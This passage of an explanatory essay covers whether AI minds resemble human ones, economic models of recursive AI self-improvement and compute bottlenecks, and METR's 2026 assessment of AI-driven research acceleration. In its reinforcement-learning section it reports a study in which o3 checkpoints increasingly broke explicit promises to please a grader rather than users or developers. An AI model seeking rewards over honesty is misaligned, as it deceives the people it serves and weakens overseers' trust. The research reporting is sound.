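In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, made a related argument against Yudkowsky's description of mind space as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner. Pope replied that real data with many dimensions almost always cluster along thin strands with vast empty gaps between them, rather than filling a sphere. He expected the minds we can build soon to cluster similarly, because few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human text.

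Pope lists eleven clever alternatives that researchers have tried, including networks that edit their own connections, and says most of them don't work very well. The approach that succeeded combines a lot of learning from prediction with a little learning from reward. He thinks the brain does much the same, and points out that the people who found this approach mostly weren't trying to copy the brain.

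Pope cited an experiment to illustrate how little trained networks may differ. Researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. He conceded that ordinary training, which adjusts all of them, is much less constrained. One reader replied that Yudkowsky could accept all this. If minds could differ in 40 ways and humans were all alike in 37 of them, those 37 would allow 137 billion combinations even with only two settings each, and all of humanity would have the same one. Pope's observations about data and methods are more useful than his count of dimensions, because they help predict which combinations developers will reach.

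### Whether networks converge

If only a few solutions work, networks that learn separately should end up alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that large networks are converging because they are all modeling the same reality. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. To compare two networks, the researchers took an item, found the other items with the most similar representations in each network, and counted how many of those items the two networks had in common.

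Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, the ones that did best on a range of tasks also represented images most similarly. Better language models also represented Wikipedia captions more like vision models represented the matching pictures, even when the language models had learned only from text and the vision models only from images. The highest score across the 1,024 picture-caption pairs was 0.16 out of 1. So of the ten pairs that each network represented as most similar to a given pair, fewer than two on average were the same. Chance alone would give a score of about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 is a strong resemblance or a weak one.

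Three studies in 2026 tested the claim more strictly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks score higher on many measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that each picture had the wrong caption, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about close neighbors remained. You, Jang and colleagues found agreement on a larger scale too, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* For each network, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links. More capable networks had more of these links in common, but the lengths of the links matched much less closely.

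Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, made the test harder by adding more items. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbor in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, on a measure that ranks all the similarities between items, language and vision models reached little more than half the agreement of two vision models.

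Separately trained networks therefore divide the world into similar broad categories, and those that learn from the same kind of data agree in much more detail. This is good evidence against a random draw. It supports Cannell less directly, because he attributes the resemblance to human text, while Huh and colleagues attribute it to the world itself. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports partial convergence among systems that learn to predict what they will see next, so some of the resemblance doesn't depend on text. If most of it comes from the world, an AI that had never read human text might still share many of our concepts. But systems that share concepts can still have different goals, which these experiments don't measure.

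### Comparing models with brains

Researchers have also compared language models with brains. They record brain activity while people read or listen, give the same words to a model, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activity. In the most cited of these studies, from 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models. On one set of recordings, the largest version of GPT-2 accounted for 100% of the variation that the researchers thought any model could explain.

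Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this success to the way Schrimpf's team had fitted the formula to some sentences and tested it on others from the same passages. Recordings made close together in time tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the words. Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that contained no information about language, only about which sentences were near each other. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 or better, and on the data behind the 100% figure it accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 had predicted. On entirely new passages, the dummy's score fell to zero. GPT-2's score also fell but stayed well above zero, so some of the resemblance is real.

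The resemblance also seems to level off early. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that larger models predicted brain activity better only up to about 7 billion parameters. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes work in which the match peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what developers use now. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that made a model's activity less like the brain's. In one comparison, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model that had kept its resemblance, though it did worse on other language tasks. A network can therefore get better at predicting what people write without becoming more like a brain, as critics of the distillation argument would expect.

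### Human errors and inhuman abilities

If models made the same mistakes as people, that would be another sign that they have copied us. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, though the answer is five. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that larger language models made this kind of mistake more often than smaller ones, but that the newer models behind ChatGPT mostly avoided it. The trouble with multiplication that Cannell mentioned has also proved a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics. Imitation may well produce human errors, but later training can remove many of them.

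Models also combine strengths and weaknesses in ways no person does. GPT-4 outscored most people on a series of difficult exams, yet it couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Cannell wrote that it knew far more than any one person but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to handle new problems. The gap Kapoor and colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks is a more recent example.

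Uneven ability makes it risky to assume that an AI with one of an expert's skills has all the others. But it doesn't prove that the AI's mind works in an alien way, since a person who had read the whole internet but had no other experience of the world would have some odd gaps too.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The distillation argument is about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The model then learns from what succeeds, whether or not any person would have done it that way.

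*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how this stage affected OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers took versions saved at different points in a run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then worked on coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

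| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought would earn a reward. The same pattern appeared even in trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during the run. The figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training.

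Students and employees also try to please whoever evaluates them, so this tendency isn't alien. But it grew during reinforcement learning, not through reading more human text, so the distillation argument gives no reason to expect it. It doesn't look like a random draw either, because the model moved toward what training rewarded, which is where Højmark and colleagues had thought to look. This suggests that an AI's motives can be quite predictable even when they aren't the ones its developers wanted.

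In 2023, Pope described reinforcement learning as a relatively small part of training. Højmark and colleagues say that the leading laboratories are scaling it up massively, though they don't give its share of the total. A larger share weakens the distillation argument, but probably more for motives than for knowledge. If a model writes 500,000 tokens while working on a task and receives only a pass or a fail, the result contains at most one bit of information, whereas the same amount of human text gives the model something to learn from at every token. Most of a model's concepts will therefore probably keep coming from humans for some time. Changing its motives may take much less information, because a model that has read about doing what its developers want and about doing what its grader rewards already knows the difference.

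Training could eventually do without human examples, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without copying human players. Language models still begin with human text and usually practice on tasks that people chose. But the more developers train them to go beyond what people have written, the less reason Cannell has to expect them to resemble us, and the less reason Byrnes has to expect them to stall near the limit of human knowledge.

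### What would settle each claim

The space of possible minds is clearly large, but it would be more useful to know how many different kinds of mind work well. Researchers could train an AI entirely in a simulated world, with no human text, until it could solve a wide range of new problems. They could then show it and a language model the same few million scenes and descriptions, and compare the two as Koepke and colleagues did. Close agreement on fine details would suggest that capable minds tend to be alike. If the two agreed only on broad categories, developers could probably build minds much less like ours.

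Researchers could test whether the kind of mind training produces is random by training the same design twenty times, with different starting numbers and different samples of data, until every version performed equally well. Then they could give each version Højmark and colleagues' test with many pairs of authorities. If the versions sided with different authorities for no traceable reason, training would be close to a random choice among the minds that perform well enough. If nearly all of them sided with the grader, the outcome would be predictable, and developers would know what they had to fix. Twenty runs of the largest models would cost too much, but researchers could start with small ones.

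A single system that learned from much less material and computation than a person needs would show that designs far better than the human one exist, but nobody has built one. Nor has anyone produced a mathematical proof, like the one about sorting five items, that no learner can do much better than people, which would rule such designs out.

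## When self-improvement would speed itself up

If an AI took over its own development, its progress could speed up or slow down, whether or not it thought like a person. Each improvement would give it more or better researchers, but would also use up one of the easier ideas. Both sides of the takeoff debate weigh these two effects using a standard method from economics.

### Two opposing effects

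Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, with A = 1 today. The standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor, δ is how productive each researcher is, and λ and β again measure how much extra labor helps and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41% because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size, A's growth rate halves by the time A quadruples.

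Human research usually follows this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep progress steady.

When AI does all the research, L equals the computing power available, K, times the efficiency of the software, A. Putting L = KA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

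Two hypothetical laboratories, both fully automated, each need six months for their first doubling. In the first, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. In the second, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, so each doubling takes 23% more time than the one before.

| Doublings of A | Total gain | Months needed if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 | Months needed if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 |
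|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| 5 | 32 | 21 | 47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 28 | 182 |

The first laboratory achieves a thousandfold gain in a little over two years, and its equation reaches a mathematical singularity at 32 months. The second takes 15 years to achieve the same gain. It never stops improving, but its progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back.

In this version of the model, A measures only how many researchers of the same ability the chips can run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord therefore calls the result an explosion of labor rather than of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making smarter researchers whenever that was more effective.

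### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. To apply their condition, you multiply the elasticities along every path by which A affects its own rate of improvement, then add up the products. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is more than 1.

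In the first imaginary laboratory, the direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.5. The path through AI labor has an elasticity of 1 × 0.8, because a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to AI labor, which speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 1.3, so progress accelerates. In the second laboratory, the total is 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7.

This form makes it easy to add other paths. For example, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. That path could push the total above 1 when software alone can't, but it is slow because it needs new chips.

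The elasticities can also change as the software improves. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

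### How strong the loop is now

To test their condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must be more than 1. One of the three is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

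Another is how much capability rises when software improves. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its effective compute rises by a factor of 2.7.

The remaining number is how much one more point of capability adds to research productivity. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each point has to add at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

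The actual effect seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

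Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because the figure relies on engineers' own estimates and making engineers faster doesn't speed up every other part of research. But they expect the effect to grow, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. If efficiency has been rising only 1.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for small models, the threshold is 42%. Research effort has probably grown faster recently as well, so the 7% figure is likely too low. We can't tell from the data with much confidence which side of the threshold AI companies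 are on.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Naam bases his estimate on the same model but concludes that the loop is five to ten times too weak, whereas 9% falls short of 15% by a factor of less than two. The results probably differ because there are two ways to estimate how much capability adds to research, and asking engineers how much faster they work gives the higher figure.

The other way is to multiply the value of one more point of capability, measured in extra copies of the same AI, by the share of research spending that goes toward running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues take a value of 0.15 to 0.3 from earlier work, which means that one more point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies. Nobody outside the companies knows the spending share, but if it were 10%, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research productivity. That is a fifth to a tenth of the threshold,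 the same gap that Naam reports.

AI workers' share of research spending can change quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If one more point is worth 30% more copies, the loop would become strong enough to speed itself up once AI workers took up about half of research spending. If it is worth only 15% more copies, the loop would fall just short even if they took up all of it. Naam's claim that the loop would be too weak even without humans therefore depends heavily on a number from research published in 2023, before AI agents did much research.

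Naam has since made a separate argument about λ in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), which reviews what happens when many AI agents work on a problem together. He found that they often finish sooner, but the benefit of adding agents falls off very quickly on harder problems. If AI research is like those harder problems, λ is small and a workforce of millions would add much less than its size suggests.

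The more favorable estimates in Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought apply to a later stage, when AI does all the research and every gain in efficiency adds fully to the workforce. Today's AI does only part of the work, so the loop could be too weak to speed itself up now and still become strong enough after full automation.

### The odds of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought starts from that later stage. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, and then gets no more chips. They estimate how much this initially speeds up software progress, whether progress then accelerates, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limit.

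One of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the initial jump treats labor and experiments as equally important. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up more, by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The two effects together give a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

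Progress then accelerates only if r, measured here as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles, is above 1. They begin with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision research and adjust it five times:

- They raise it to 2.8 because efficient training also produces smarter researchers.
- They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training.
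- They lower it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7 because, on fixed hardware, researchers couldn't find easy gains at each new scale.
- They lower it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI does all the research.

Several of these adjustments are mostly guesswork, and a slightly larger cut at any step would have brought the result below 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 to allow for this. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling.

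They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, from software and chips combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so without better chips, it takes six years' worth of software progress to equal three years of overall progress.

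Much of the likely speed comes from the initial jump. They assume that software has recently been doubling in usefulness every three months, and an eightfold jump in pace cuts this to about 11 days. If the pace then stayed constant, a year would contain about 32 doublings, equal to eight years of software progress or four years of overall progress at the recent rate. In the median case, r is below 1 by the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale. A takeoff could therefore last less than a year with little or no acceleration, if full automation made research fast enough at the start.

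Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless someone finds a radically new approach to AI. They also say they have little confidence in their exact numbers.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips could hold back even an enormous workforce. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company will use σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor eventually achieves almost nothing.

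A common formula for combining two inputs shows how low the limit can be. Let Y be the pace of research and let compute and labor have equal weight:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

With today's K, L and Y normalized to 1 and K held fixed, Y can never rise above 2^(−1/ρ) if ρ is negative, because L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows.

| σ | ρ | Fastest possible research, as a multiple of today's pace |
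|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No limit |

One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make it at most six times as fast. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is 1 when calculating their odds, so the odds don't account for this limit.

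Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover parts of 2014 to 2024 and contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which means labor can easily replace compute.

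Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. This version counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. Each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the training runs grew so quickly. The companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute. On this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

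We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second result badly wrong. The first result isn't very stable either. When they calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. By the formula above, though, a σ of 0.89 would still let research run about 300 times as fast as today.

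### The case against a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, argues that figures from manufacturing make the limit look too low. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, far outside the range where the formula has been tested. Economists also tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

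Davidson adds that the manufacturing data describe more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the hopeless ones early, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable ways to save on equipment.

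His most interesting argument concerns near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that there are enough chips to run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. But the companies also hired many more researchers during those years, and some of the gains that look like better algorithms may have come from the growth in training runs itself. We can't be sure that progress would have continued at the same pace if the hiring and the growth in training runs had both stopped.

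Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute hardly matters while AI labor is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, but it can matter a great deal at 100,000 times. He gives a 10–40% chance that training efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in under a year despite the bottleneck. If he's right, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent a takeoff from starting, but it could limit how far it went before somebody had to build more chips.

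### How long each round takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement helps at once, but somebody first has to test it, build it into a model and start using that model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that whether growth can reach a singularity depends more on this delay, called the generation time, than on the size of each improvement.

Ord's theorem has two conditions for a singularity. Generation times have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and the improvements have to add up to infinity. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are. But if generation times shrink quickly enough, even a constant improvement per generation produces a singularity.

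The series of doublings in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, which take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets both conditions. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already used such a series in 1985 to model an intelligence explosion. If no generation can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months in total, but the fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, and every later one also takes three months. The gain is then 32-fold after four years, instead of infinite, and 512-fold after five years. Growth is still very fast, but it is now an ordinary exponential.

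Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, though its length depends on the loop. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, while designing a better main training run takes months and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model at their center stays the same.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a separate model. He divides how much an improvement helps later research by how quickly research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, R. Improvements compound if R is more than 1, but their effect can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 3 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows at most ninefold in a year. More researchers or chips can't make it grow faster than this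 limit unless they also shorten the cycle.

### Days or months

In these models, whether a takeoff could take only days depends more on generation time than on anything else. If each generation doubles A, a thousandfold gain takes about ten generations. Ten generations take two and a half years if each lasts three months, ten weeks if each lasts a week, and ten days if each lasts a day. A large training run now takes three months or more, so a takeoff that began at today's pace could finish in days only if AI found very large improvements that didn't require a new training run.

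AI could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Cutting a three-month run to one day would take a 90-fold gain, if enough chips could work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI keeps shortening its training runs, and the odds hardly changed. If software has as much room for improvement as they think, a takeoff might reach a pace of days near its end, after months of slower progress.

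A takeoff of months doesn't require a singularity, and it may not even require λ to be larger than β. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, every year would bring a decade of progress. The acceleration condition and the elasticity of substitution determine how long a high speed would last and how much higher it could go.

Ord also warns against reading too much into a measurement of the loop at one moment. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential but would never reach a singularity. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence that progress will accelerate, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

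### What companies could measure

AI companies could answer some of these questions with figures they already have. If they published how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI workers, outsiders could check whether the loop is close to the threshold or, as Naam thinks, several times too weak. Publishing the total compute used to train each recent model would also narrow estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing.

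Other answers would take experiments. A company could give its newest model to a random half of its research teams while the rest kept the previous one. After a few months, it could compare how much the two groups had improved its training methods, instead of asking them how much time they had saved. It could also give some teams more AI labor, some more compute and some both. If extra labor helped only the teams that also got more compute, labor and compute would be complements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

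Ord recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times, both for main training runs and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Burtsev would add the share of AI-generated improvements that make it into the next model, since an idea that fails testing or is never used does not strengthen the loop.

A company would have to repeat these measurements with each new model, because the elasticities are changing. According to Burtsev, a loop that has just become strong enough to sustain itself can look like ordinary progress at first. A company that compared the effect of one more point of capability from model to model might notice that effect rising from 9% toward 15% before its models' test scores began to rise faster.

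## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI companies publish few measurements of how much AI speeds up their research, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR see many of its own. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether research effort reinvested in AI produces further progress.

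### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

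The figure depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

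How fast progress appears also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. That view is hard to defend once Anthropic's recent internal models are included. The tests are limited because they consist of tasks with clear answers and because Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many of them.

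METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI helped in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Revenue growth could also have contributed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and money buys staff, data and chips for experiments as well as bigger training runs. METR saw figures for some of these, but readers can't see how it weighed them.

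METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also acknowledged that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's own public estimate was a little lower. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already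 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The speed-up was larger than some specialists had predicted. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Yet METR also reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

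### From faster models to faster researchers

If models are improving twice as fast, the people who build them must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through more training compute and through better software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the extra speed. Let P be the new overall pace, with the old pace as 1, and let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software must then improve q times as fast as before, where

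q = (P − 1 + s) / s

If software and compute used to contribute equally, s is 0.5, and doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of software progress. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally to software progress. Without extra compute for experiments, labor has to speed up by a factor of q² to speed up software progress by a factor of q.

| Overall pace (old pace = 1) | Software pace needed | Speed-up of researchers needed |
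|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

A doubled pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She compares this to having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues. But her estimate is very uncertain, since the table shows that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace corresponds to researchers working 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

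Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her guess. Self-reports like this have been wrong before. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning participants and 4% for new recruits, though neither result clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the true effect could be much larger among the people and tasks the trial missed, and the trial used tools from late 2025.

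In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The phrase "twice as fast" causes some of the confusion because it can describe either the research or the models. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) guessed in July that research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's rule gives a similar figure, a fourfold gain in productivity, for doubling software progress. Doubling the rate at which models improve takes roughly a ninefold gain, because growth in training compute doesn't speed up along with the research.

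### Google DeepMind's steady line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

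In a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited it with better models and a faster release schedule, with four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

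Both statements may be true. AI could be doing a lot of DeepMind's research while the overall pace stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. The interview also followed three more releases that the October data can't have fully covered. But releasing four versions of one model in five weeks doesn't amount to four generations of progress, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much faster the models were improving. The October report is better evidence on speed because it compared the pace with an earlier one.

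### How much work AI does and how fast research goes

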